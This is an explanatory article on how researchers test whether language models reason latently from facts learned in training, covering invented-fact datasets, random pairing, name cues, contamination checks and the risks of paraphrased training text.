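# How to test whether language models reason from knowledge learned in training

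## What these experiments try to show

A language model does out-of-context reasoning when it reaches a conclusion from facts it learned in training, and neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the text it is working on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce a continuation. They clearly repeat facts from their training data, but it is much harder to establish whether they can combine two of those facts without writing anything down in between. Since 2023, researchers have tested this largely by teaching models facts about invented people, places and companies.

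In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025), researchers train a model on separate documents about an invented couple and city. One contains the sentence "Russ is married to Hay" and another contains "Hay was born in Showing". The researchers then ask the model which city Russ's spouse was born in and instruct it to give only the answer. The question mentions neither Hay nor Showing, so a model that correctly answers "Showing" appears to have looked up Russ's spouse and then that person's birthplace.

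Developers who remove dangerous knowledge from training data need to know whether a model could still infer it from hints in the remaining documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern. People who supervise models by reading their written reasoning also need to know how much a model can work out without writing out the steps.

### Some terms from machine learning

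A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The names in the example are odd because the experimenters wanted each name to be a single token for one of their models.) Given some tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. One round of this computation is called a forward pass. Its result depends on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, which training adjusts.

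Training works by prediction. The model receives real text, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that the algorithm drives down is the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If a model gives the answer "Showing" a probability of 1/2, its loss on that answer is 0.69. The loss is 4.6 at a probability of 1/100 and zero at a probability of 1.

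Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from books, web pages and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more specialized body of text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the example of about 4 trillion tokens for pretraining and 0.6 billion for the fine-tuning that teaches a model to hold a conversation. In most experiments on out-of-context reasoning, researchers add invented facts by fine-tuning, because few research groups can afford to pretrain a large model for a test.

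Chance also affects the results. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed can affect the order of the training examples and the starting values of parameters. Two runs on the same sentences about Russ and Hay can therefore produce models that answer differently, so careful experimenters repeat the training with several seeds.

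The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter gives a trained model. A chain of thought (CoT) is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. For a question about Russ, it might be "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." In a no-CoT test, the model must answer immediately, without writing such steps. Any reasoning it does in this test is latent, meaning that it happens inside the model's computation.

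### Facts in the prompt and facts in training

The same question about Russ can test different abilities, depending on where the two facts appear and whether the model is allowed to write out its steps.

| Where the two facts are | Written steps | What a right answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Allowed | Reading two sentences and writing out the link |
| In the prompt | Forbidden | Linking two visible sentences internally |
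| In training documents | Allowed | Recalling Hay, writing the name, then recalling where Hay was born |
| In training documents | Forbidden | Recalling and linking both facts internally |

Only the last row is out-of-context reasoning as defined here. The third row looks similar but is much easier. Once the model has written "Hay", the name is in its context, and only a one-hop question remains, meaning one that a single fact answers. The original question is a two-hop question because it needs two facts. These facts, both learned in training, are the premises, and Hay, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity that connects them.

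Studies define out-of-context reasoning differently. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave the first definition, which is the ability to recall facts from training and use them at test time, even though the prompt does not directly relate to them. They took the phrase "out-of-context" from earlier work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Evans (2026), a co-author of several of these studies, wrote a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, which instead requires that the model reach a conclusion by non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the text before it. This definition includes arithmetic done without intermediate steps, even though all the numbers are in the prompt, and by the same logic it would include the second row of the table. *Generalization or Hallucination?* also counts implications that a model draws by associating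 concepts with no causal link, so both false and sound conclusions qualify. These differences matter when comparing results, since a model can do well under one definition and poorly under another.

### Three forms of the test

The Russ question is an example of the most common form of test, in which a model has to combine stated facts. The facts may be relations between invented people or between abstract symbols. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues train on statements such as a < b and b < c and then ask about a < c. The facts may also be real, as in Evans's example, where the model has to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing out any steps has presumably found the year, 1989, and then the winner.

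In a second form, the model has to act on a description. As in the study by Berglund and colleagues, the training text might state that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German and that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin. Researchers then ask the model, in English, how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. A correct reply is in German, but the training text contains no sample of Pangolin's German, so the model has to produce the behavior from the description alone.

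In the third form, no document states the crucial fact, and the model has to infer a hidden rule or value from scattered examples. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a place labeled only "City 50337". Each distance fits many locations, but together they identify Paris. The researchers then asked the models what City 50337 is, which country it is in and what people commonly eat there. In other versions of the test, the model has to infer a coin's bias from individual tosses, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. The hidden rule can also concern the model's own behavior. Models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code have described the code they write as insecure, a result that *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) puts in the same category.

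These forms of reasoning probably happen at different times. For a two-hop question, Evans assumes that the model reasons in the forward pass, after it receives the question. For a hidden rule, some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store many examples. Treutlein and colleagues favor this explanation of their own results. Their models did worse with the same kind of examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, so it is unlikely that the fine-tuned models recalled the examples and worked out the rule only when questioned.

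### Other explanations of a right answer

Evans writes in the primer that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned or simply memorized the response. With real facts, the best researchers can do is pick questions whose answers a model is very unlikely to have memorized. Even for the Taylor Swift question, Evans qualifies the claim with "probably".

Some web page may list Swift's birth and Cela's prize together among the events of 1989. A model trained on that page could answer with one lookup when the experimenter assumes it needs two. The Russ and Hay example guards against this because nobody had written about the couple before the experiment.

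Even when the facts are invented, the experiment's own training text can leak the conclusion. Researchers often train on many rewordings of each fact, and a careless one could mention that Russ married a woman from Showing. The test would then measure recall instead of reasoning, because the conclusion is already in the training data.

The prompt can also help too much. Suppose the question about Russ's spouse offers a choice of four cities, and only Showing appeared in the fine-tuning text. A model could choose Showing because it is familiar. In the chatbot test, a question written in German would similarly spoil the experiment, since models tend to reply in the language of the question.

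Shortcuts, which reach the right answer without the inference under test, are harder to spot. Balesni and colleagues point out that if the sentences about Russ and Hay are in the same document, training can make "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing". The model may then never need Hay. In a cruder case, half the spouses in a dataset come from Showing, so a model that answers "Showing" to every question is right half the time. A score therefore means little without the chance level, the score that guessing among the possible answers would produce.

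The model may also have written out the steps. It may ignore the instruction and reply "Hay's birthplace, Showing", which a grading program that searches for the city's name will accept. Some commercial models also write a chain of thought that the user does not see. Unless the experimenter has switched this hidden reasoning off, a one-word reply doesn't prove that the model wrote nothing else.

### Other explanations of a wrong answer

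A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret. The model may have learned "Russ is married to Hay" only as a sequence of words, so it can complete the sentence but can't name Russ's spouse when the question is phrased differently. In that case, it lacks a premise it needs for the inference. Researchers can check for this by asking both one-hop questions separately. Unless the model answers both correctly, a failure on the two-hop question is little evidence about its reasoning. The check is imperfect, because the model may retrieve a fact about Hay when the question names Hay but not when Hay is an unnamed intermediate step.

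The answer may also come in the wrong format. A model could give the country instead of the city, or add an explanation that a strict grading program rejects. It could also respond that it has no information about anyone named Russ. Chat models often learn to decline questions about unfamiliar people, and Treutlein and colleagues found that models without their fine-tuning often refused to answer the test questions, which made their scores artificially low.

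A more basic worry is that the training was unlike pretraining. A model normally learns facts from varied documents mixed in with far more unrelated text, but it learned the facts about Russ and Hay from a small, monotonous dataset near the end of training. Berglund and colleagues thought this could bias their results in either direction. A larger and more varied dataset might make a particular fact harder to retrieve, but it might also give the model more knowledge to connect the fact to. For the same reason, Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial setups can cause "spurious failures."

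Artificial training can make models look better than more realistic training would, as well as worse. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that controlled two-hop studies train models to predict only the answer, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict every token. With answer-only training, two of three variants of a model they designed answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly. When they trained the design on every token, its accuracy on those questions rose and then declined.

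Accuracy can miss a change in the model's predictions because it records only whether the answer was right. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives "Showing" as the birth city of Russ's spouse from one in a thousand to one in ten, but the model still ranks another city higher. Accuracy is zero both times, while the loss falls from 6.9 to 2.3. A control would be needed to tell whether the model had begun to connect the two facts or had only learned that Showing is a city.

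## Invented facts as a guard against prior knowledge

A model can't have read newly invented facts in pretraining, but it might still guess them, so they protect an experiment only to the extent that it can't.

### Building the facts

An experimenter starts with lists of names, pairs them at random and writes related facts into separate documents. Before any training, the experimenter confirms that the model scores at chance on the test questions.

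Balesni and colleagues made 693 triplets, each with a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. For 450 of them, the training data had the two one-hop questions and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without, so that the model could learn to answer two-hop questions. For the other 243, it had only the one-hop questions, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote every question and answer in 30 wordings, which gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

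To see whether the model is only guessing, researchers compare its loss on the correct answers with its loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. A model that has learned only which cities occur in the dataset has about the same loss on both. A lower loss on the correct answers means that the model can connect questions to their answers, but it may be using a hint in the name instead of reasoning.

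A low score from the untrained model can also be falsely reassuring. If the cities are invented and the question is open-ended, the model will score near zero even if the names contain many hints, because it has never seen the possible answers. The check is more informative when the prompt lists those answers.

### Why random pairing matters more than strange names

Suppose a test asks where invented people were born, and 20 cities are equally likely answers. A model that guesses at random is right 5% of the time. But if the experimenter chose birthplaces that suit the names, and each name narrows the possible answers to five cities, a model that knows nothing about these people can score 20%. A score of 18% would then look like more than three times chance, although guessing from the names alone would do better.

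Random pairing solves this even if the names remain suggestive. Let g(c) be the probability that the model guesses city c after reading a name. If every city is equally likely to be correct whatever the name, the model's expected score is

Σ g(c) × 1/20 = 1/20

because the guessing probabilities add up to 1. An Italian name may push the model toward Milan, but its owner is just as likely to come from Osaka.

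Invented facts guard against prior knowledge by being hard to guess, not by using strange names. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes a small dataset of 20 invented capital cities, each famous for an animal. Some of the names are odd, such as Uxendal, and others, such as Willowcreek, could be on a real map. Willowcreek is famous for penguins, which nobody would guess. If it were famous for beavers, the fact would be just as fictional but much easier to guess.

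Invented facts can also use familiar words. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) randomly assign an animal to each continent, for example a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia, and then train a model on the statement that the emblem of Paris is a crab.

Their results also show how random pairing can fail. Mehri and Schütze train models on only some of the places and then ask about others, such as Munich. Models can often answer "crab" for a European city whose emblem they never saw, because they already know which cities are European. Across 70 such relations and eleven models, this worked best when a simple classifier could identify the original category, such as the continent, from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to study this effect, but in a test of out-of-context reasoning it would let prior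 knowledge leak into the answers. If every French character in a dataset came from Showing, a model could give the birthplace of a French character it had learned nothing about. The experimenter therefore has to randomize person by person, because randomizing by group leaves a pattern the model can use.

### What names give away

When the pairing is not fully random, names can be very informative. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini personal names and asked it to choose among 99 nationalities. Its first choice was right about 76% of the time, compared with 1% for a blind guess, and its top five choices included the right answer about 88% of the time. The model may have read about some of these people, so its accuracy could be a little lower for invented people.

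Even careful datasets may contain such hints. In a later experiment, Balesni and colleagues connect invented people to real things, such as countries and programming languages. One of these people, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess Finland and answer a question about her country of birth without having learned anything about her. Comparing the loss on correct answers with the loss on shuffled answers would not expose this, because shuffling also separates the name from the country it suggests. Her favorite programming language, Scala, is much safer because her name offers no obvious clue to it.

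First names also suggest gender and age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse had six models fill blanks in sentences with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, gender influenced the choice most, followed by age, the popularity of the name and race. A model asked to name Russ's spouse may therefore choose only among women's names. If half of 20 candidates are women, and all the husbands in the dataset have wives, the chance of a correct guess doubles from 5% to 10%.

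Family names narrow the possible answers further. *PhantomWiki* (2025) describes a program that generates fictional worlds in which characters get first names that match their gender and surnames that match their family tree. This makes the families believable, but it also means that the answer to a question about someone's brother is probably a man with the same surname. PhantomWiki supplies its articles in the prompt, but anyone who fine-tunes a model on such a world instead would have to account for these clues when calculating the chance level.

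An invented name may also belong to a real person. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, checked for this in Pythia, a family of models whose entire pretraining text is public. They had a language model replace real names with invented ones, then counted how often samples of both occurred in that text. Depending on the type of fact, the median was 112 to 1,989 occurrences for real names and 0 to 2 for invented ones. Invented names of people occurred most often, as expected, because the researchers had asked for names with a similar background, such as Australian-sounding replacements for an Australian cyclist. Some invented names could still be common even though the median is near zero. Researchers who use a commercial model can't run this check unless its developer publishes the training text.

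### Stock names in text written by language models

Many researchers have a language model write their invented facts, which saves work but produces repetitive material. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using simple prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and a character named Elias in 26.5%.

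Such habits can spoil a dataset in two ways. Several characters may share a name, so that the model learns contradictory facts about "Elias." The tested model may also have the same habits as the model that wrote the facts, and could then guess that Elias keeps a lighthouse without having learned it.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared eight ways of reducing repetition, using 20 models and 44,782 stories. Banning known stock names was not enough, because the models began to overuse other names, and the share of names that occur in civil registries fell by more than half. In a better method, the model wrote the story with placeholders and proposed several sets of names. A program then chose among the sets, keeping count of names already used. This lowered the probability that two randomly chosen characters shared a first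 name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Among the 4,950 possible pairs in a dataset of 100 characters, that would cut the number sharing a first name from about 360 to about 20. For short facts like those about Russ and Hay, it is simpler to have a program draw names from a list, without a language model.

### FictionalQA

The problems of generated text are especially clear in FictionalQA, a dataset by Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025). They wanted invented facts in documents that look like ordinary web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o first wrote 100 short premises for fictional events. To vary them, the researchers put a year and some random words in each prompt. They also told the model to avoid science fiction themes such as time travel. GPT-4o then expanded each premise into a structured sheet of people, places, dates and causes, and turned each sheet into 15 documents. The resulting 1,500 documents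 were news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts.

GPT-4o also wrote five questions per document, 7,500 in total, and tried to answer each one twice. In the "blind" attempt it saw only the question. In the "informed" attempt it also saw the document, to check whether the document supports an answer. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o failed to answer blind and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

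Kirchenbauer and colleagues then trained several models from the Llama and Gemma families on the documents, but not on the questions. In the training data, 5% of the samples were fictional and the rest were ordinary web text. In earlier trials with 50% or 100% fiction, the models apparently memorized the text without ever improving on new documents.

To measure memorization, the researchers gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models almost never did so before training, which suggests the documents were new to them, but succeeded more often as training repeated the documents. To measure knowledge of the facts, the researchers used four-option multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the structured sheets alone fitted them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. A bare list of facts may therefore be a poor way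 to teach them, although the models also saw each sheet more often than each document because there were far fewer sheets.

The most troubling result came from training on two-thirds of the events and testing on all of them. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose as follows.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
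| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on events it had, so most of the gain can't come from learning individual facts. The model seems to have learned what answers in this fictional world tend to look like. A Llama model that the researchers trained only on web text showed no such gain, so the fictional documents must have caused it.

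Poor answer options explain some of the gain. The researchers assembled the options from answers to other questions, and many were easy to rule out. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, even ones that asked for a person. Of the questions on left-out events that the model newly got right, 30% were ones it had previously answered with this phrase. Easy options probably also explain why the larger models started above the 25% chance level. The blind check could not prevent this because GPT-4o answered without seeing any options, and a question that is impossible to answer that way may be easy to answer by elimination.

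Kirchenbauer and colleagues also report that many generated questions were duplicates and that some differently worded questions had the same answer. Some options were near-copies of the correct answer, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity." They suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended. They have since released another set of options, written by a newer model that could see the source document, with four blind and four informed attempts at each question.

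### Other ways to check for contamination

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built the same dataset twice in *SynthWorlds* to measure contamination. They took connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote one set of documents with the real names and a parallel set with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and if Toronto becomes Metrovale, its university becomes the University of Metrovale. The questions require the same reasoning in both sets. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the questions with real names and near zero on those with invented ones, so the renaming had removed almost all of the useful prior knowledge.

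*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) also keeps the structure of real data, but with about 25,000 invented entities. A language model invented country names, which were assigned at random to the real countries' positions in the data. The model then named each remaining entity given only the invented names of that entity's neighbors, so no real name could influence the choice. This procedure guards against prior knowledge by design, without a separate test, and it may introduce new hints if a city's name sounds like its country's.

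*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) takes facts from maps of 14 small cities and replaces all the names with codes such as C-TRAIN-001. The codes carry no hints of culture or language, but their numbering can still reveal information. For instance, a model could guess which street is near which shop if neighboring places get consecutive numbers.

Researchers can use real news from after the model's pretraining data ends instead of inventing facts. *SEAT* (2025) uses a dataset of such news alongside two synthetic ones. The text is natural, but the people and places are often familiar, so a model may be able to predict some of the events.

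Invented facts also don't stay new once they are published. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately added an existing set of 130 invented facts to the pretraining data. An experiment that used those facts to test a Gaperon model would be using facts from the model's own training data. This is a good reason to generate new names and pairings for each experiment, as PhantomWiki and the FictionalQA program allow.

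### New facts that use familiar skills

Random pairing makes a fact new, but the model may already have the skill needed to act on it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They checked the 300 training questions and answers for each chatbot to make sure none contained a sample of its behavior. They then showed the model examples of one chatbot's replies, as if the model had written them, and asked for its name.

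They also asked for the name without any examples, which shows whether the model simply favors one chatbot. Only GPT-4o passed the test, and only for Pangolin. It named Pangolin more often after seeing German replies than before, but it named Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o could already recognize and write German, so it connected a new name to a familiar behavior, which is a narrower achievement than learning a new behavior from a description. Familiarity may also be why Pangolin was the easiest case, but three chatbots are too few to tell.

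### When the facts are too artificial

The invented facts that are hardest to guess can also be hard to learn, even for a model that reasons well. A nonsense name such as Kryxivia usually consists of several tokens, and the model has to produce all of them correctly. If it gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole name has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Losses are also hard to compare between names of different lengths.

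Balesni and colleagues avoid this by choosing single-token names. A single probability then measures the whole answer, and the bridge entity is easier to look for inside the model. But few plausible names are single tokens. The model has often seen "Hay" and "Showing" with other meanings, so it has to learn to treat them as names. Mehri and Schütze have a less restrictive solution. They allow longer answers but start each with a different token, and they score only that token.

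Implausible facts may also conflict with what the model learned in training. To avoid this, Mehri and Schütze present their facts, such as "the emblem of Italy shows the crab", as the contents of a novel rather than as claims about the real world. Balesni and colleagues similarly tell the model that the questions are about characters from a fictional saga.

Prior knowledge can interfere even when the invented part is a neutral label. In the city experiment from *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 models tended to identify a city labeled with a number as Istanbul when it was Ankara, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attributed this to a strong bias toward famous cities and used only large, well-known ones in the main experiment. Otherwise, they might have mistaken this bias for an inability to infer locations.

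Gu and colleagues point out that failure on invented facts alone is therefore ambiguous, because the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack background knowledge it normally relies on. Their paired worlds help separate these explanations. When they put the relevant documents in the prompt, models did as well with the invented names as with the real ones, and sometimes better. Realistic invented names evidently need not make the reasoning harder, at least when the model can read the facts. The same may not be true of facts learned by fine-tuning, and Balesni and colleagues address that doubt by combining one invented fact with one real one.

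## Paraphrased training text as a requirement and a confound

A model can memorize a sentence that states an invented fact and still be unable to use the fact. Researchers usually deal with this by training on many paraphrases of each fact. This works, but the paraphrases mostly come from another language model, which may add content the experimenter did not intend.

### The chatbot experiments of 2023

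Berglund and colleagues had this problem in their chatbot study. They fine-tuned OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in a text, Narwhal labels a text's sentiment, and Quokka always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest." The training text had no examples of the chatbots doing these tasks. For each of 100 questions per chatbot, the researchers gave the model the chatbot's name and an input, then checked whether it replied as that chatbot should.

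In the first experiment, the training data had 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. The model scored at most 6%, and did better after one pass through the data than after five. GPT-3 scored 2% without fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases per chatbot. They wrote five versions of each description by hand and had ChatGPT produce the rest, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin." Accuracy rose to 17%. To teach the model that a chatbot's description predicts its behavior, they also added demonstrations in some runs, which are sample conversations with three chatbots that were not part of the test. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, GPT-3 reached about 37%, but with demonstrations alone it did no better than the untrained model.

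Berglund and colleagues varied the share of paraphrases in a dataset of fixed size, so the paraphrases did not help merely by adding text. Accuracy was about zero when every description was a copy, and clearly above the 2% baseline when only 10% were paraphrases. The researchers concluded that paraphrasing was necessary and sufficient for out-of-context reasoning in their setup.

The averages combine very different tasks. In the runs with demonstrations, GPT-3 answered almost all of Quokka's questions correctly and almost none of Pangolin's or Albatross's. Quokka only requires the model to repeat a fixed phrase from its description. A perfect score on one task in seven adds 14 points to the average, so an average of 17% is weaker evidence than it looks. Raccoon (70%) and Aardvark (60%) are better evidence, because their descriptions don't contain the antonyms or calling codes that the answers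 require.

In a third experiment, the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance by its maker, so the model had to combine information from two documents. Meta's LLaMA-13B had the best average score, at 9%. Most scores were close to zero except on the German task, where GPT-3 models succeeded on most questions with one prompt. The researchers argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this.

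They also tested whether models could recall a chatbot's description from a new prompt. Even the smallest models learned to do this, but they remained much worse at acting on the description. Paraphrases can therefore teach a model a premise without enabling it to draw conclusions from it.

### Why paraphrases help

Part of the explanation is that a model trained on one fixed text may attach a fact to the surrounding words instead of to the person it is about. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

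| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

Even the models that failed had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. To find out what went wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. For models trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier could not identify the employer until just before the employer's name appeared. These models had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university. A question that gives only the person's name lacks most of those cues. For models trained on varied, shuffled biographies, the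 classifier could identify nearly all the facts as soon as the model had read the name.

Reordering matters because it breaks up these chains of cues. When the researchers shuffled the sentences in each biography but always put the birth date before the birth city, the model still predicted the city much better after seeing the date. Using the full name in every sentence instead of "he" or "she" also helped, presumably because it put the name next to each fact.

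Rewording may not be enough if every version puts the same two names close together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, researchers wrote each invented fact about capitals and animals in ten ways, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." Models learned to answer direct questions about these facts perfectly. But they gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is", which suggests that they had learned only that the two names occur together.

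The researchers also wrote a version that never states the facts directly. For example, a passage might assign colors to several cities, including green to Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is green. Llama 3 8B scored 92.5% on two-hop questions after training on these passages, compared with 38.8% after training on the ten direct wordings. Besides breaking up word pairs, the indirect passages may also train a kind of two-step inference, because predicting the color of Andoria's capital requires connecting the country to a city and the city to its color.

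Varied text can also teach a model how to respond to different kinds of questions. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on invented capitals. They trained one copy only on plain statements and the other on five forms of each fact, including a question, a dialogue and an instruction. They then taught both copies the same new capitals using only plain statements. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form that was not in either copy's training text, the first copy almost never gave the new capital, while the second did so 97.7% of the time.

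The earlier facts helped even when they were false. Training on wrong capitals in a single label-and-colon form raised accuracy on the new prompt from zero to 64%. Plain rewordings helped much less. At a low exposure of 5%, accuracy was 38.1% with varied request forms and 0.3% with reworded statements. So if a set of paraphrases includes questions and dialogues, some of its benefit may come from familiarity with the test format.

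Varying the training text seems to help even when it adds no information. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens in the text a model reads during training but left the tokens it has to predict unchanged. The model never sees the same input twice, so it can't rely on one exact sequence of words. This raised accuracy on questions about documents describing 24 fictitious companies from 13.6% to 26.4%. A variant that blanked out tokens reached 26.8% using only the original documents, while ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text reached 22.4%. Combining corrupted text with paraphrases worked best. The questions tested whether the model had learned the documents, so the results explain how premises become available to a model but not how it combines them.

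### What a paraphrase can add

Berglund and colleagues prompted ChatGPT for "much more varied sentences" and listed phrases that each one had to contain, such as "German." A program then discarded any sentence that lacked them. The program could not detect added details, which the paraphrases sometimes contained, so the researchers checked by hand that none of the paraphrases showed a chatbot performing its task.

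The risk grows as the text differs more from the original sentence. The following examples start from the fact that Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing.

| Change | Example | Test it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Russ is the spouse of Hay. | Usually none |
| Reordering | Hay is married to Russ. | Whether the model can infer the reverse of a fact |
| Added background | Russ and Hay spent their honeymoon in Showing. | The two-hop question, through an association between Russ and Showing |
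| Consequence of one fact | Russ is no longer single. | Whether the model can infer that consequence |
| Consequence of both facts | Russ's spouse comes from Showing. | The two-hop question, by stating its answer |

Whether a paraphrase is a leak depends on the conclusion being tested. "Hay is married to Russ" invalidates an experiment on reversal but is harmless in a test of whether the model can infer where Russ's spouse was born. In the chatbot test, the equivalent of the last row is a sentence such as "Ask Pangolin about the weather and it will reply 'Es ist sonnig'," which shows the behavior the model is supposed to produce from a description.

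Many prompts for generating training text explicitly ask for such consequences. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) includes prompts that request a series of paraphrases "followed by a list of implications." This makes sense if the goal is for the model to know as much as possible, but text that states the implications can't be used to test whether the model can draw them itself.

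Experiments with invented facts also blur the boundary. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers had a language model write 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies that "state or imply" the fact. They generated the test questions separately and kept them out of the training data. This suits their test, which measures knowledge of the facts themselves. In a test of reasoning, keeping the questions separate would prevent the model from memorizing them, but a document could still contain the conclusion in other words.

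Varied text also helps for reasons other than leaked conclusions. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that require the model to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model had to give the right conclusion to pass strict grading, but only had to state the relevant fact to pass lenient grading. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact but fails to apply it.

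After training on one repeated statement, this gap was 26 to 28 percentage points. With 24 varied examples it fell to 3 to 4 points, but some of those examples spelled out consequences of the fact. The researchers therefore ran a control in which all 24 examples only asked for the fact or restated it. With the same number of training steps, the gap fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on examples that spelled out consequences.

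This is the most direct evidence that paraphrases do more than leak answers, but the control covered only 32 facts and one model with 4 billion parameters. The gap between stating a fact and applying it can also narrow because the model states the fact less often, even if it applies the fact no better. The questions combined an invented fact with ordinary knowledge, such as the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which may be easier than combining two invented facts.

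### Training on conclusions that a model has written

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, added conclusions to the training text on purpose. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and four main datasets:

- One hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon." The test is whether the model prefers the correct reversal, that glon are less dangerous than femp, to a contradictory one.
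- Sixty-nine pairs of statements that together imply a third. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon," the model should conclude that all troff are yomp.
- Descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The model reads the name first and later has to identify the person from the description.
- A network of 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties. It follows the structure of real categories, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The facts appear across 2,200 short articles, and the tests include reversals, chains of two facts and categories about which the model has read only one fact.

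For each dataset, the researchers compared a model with the training documents in its prompt to one fine-tuned on them. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. The difference was greatest for the celebrities. The model with the documents in its prompt identified nearly all of them from their descriptions, whereas the fine-tuned model identified almost none and always preferred the names that had come at the end of sentences in training.

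Putting the documents in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the nonsense comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the odd words made a long prompt harder to use, so they tested this by giving the celebrities nonsense names. The model's accuracy with the documents in its prompt dropped considerably. The gap between the two methods therefore depends partly on the vocabulary, and a small gap need not mean that fine-tuning has worked well. On the network of categories, the fine-tuned model did better than chance even on reversals. They suggest that related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has read that eagles have wings has some reason to associate eagles with birds.

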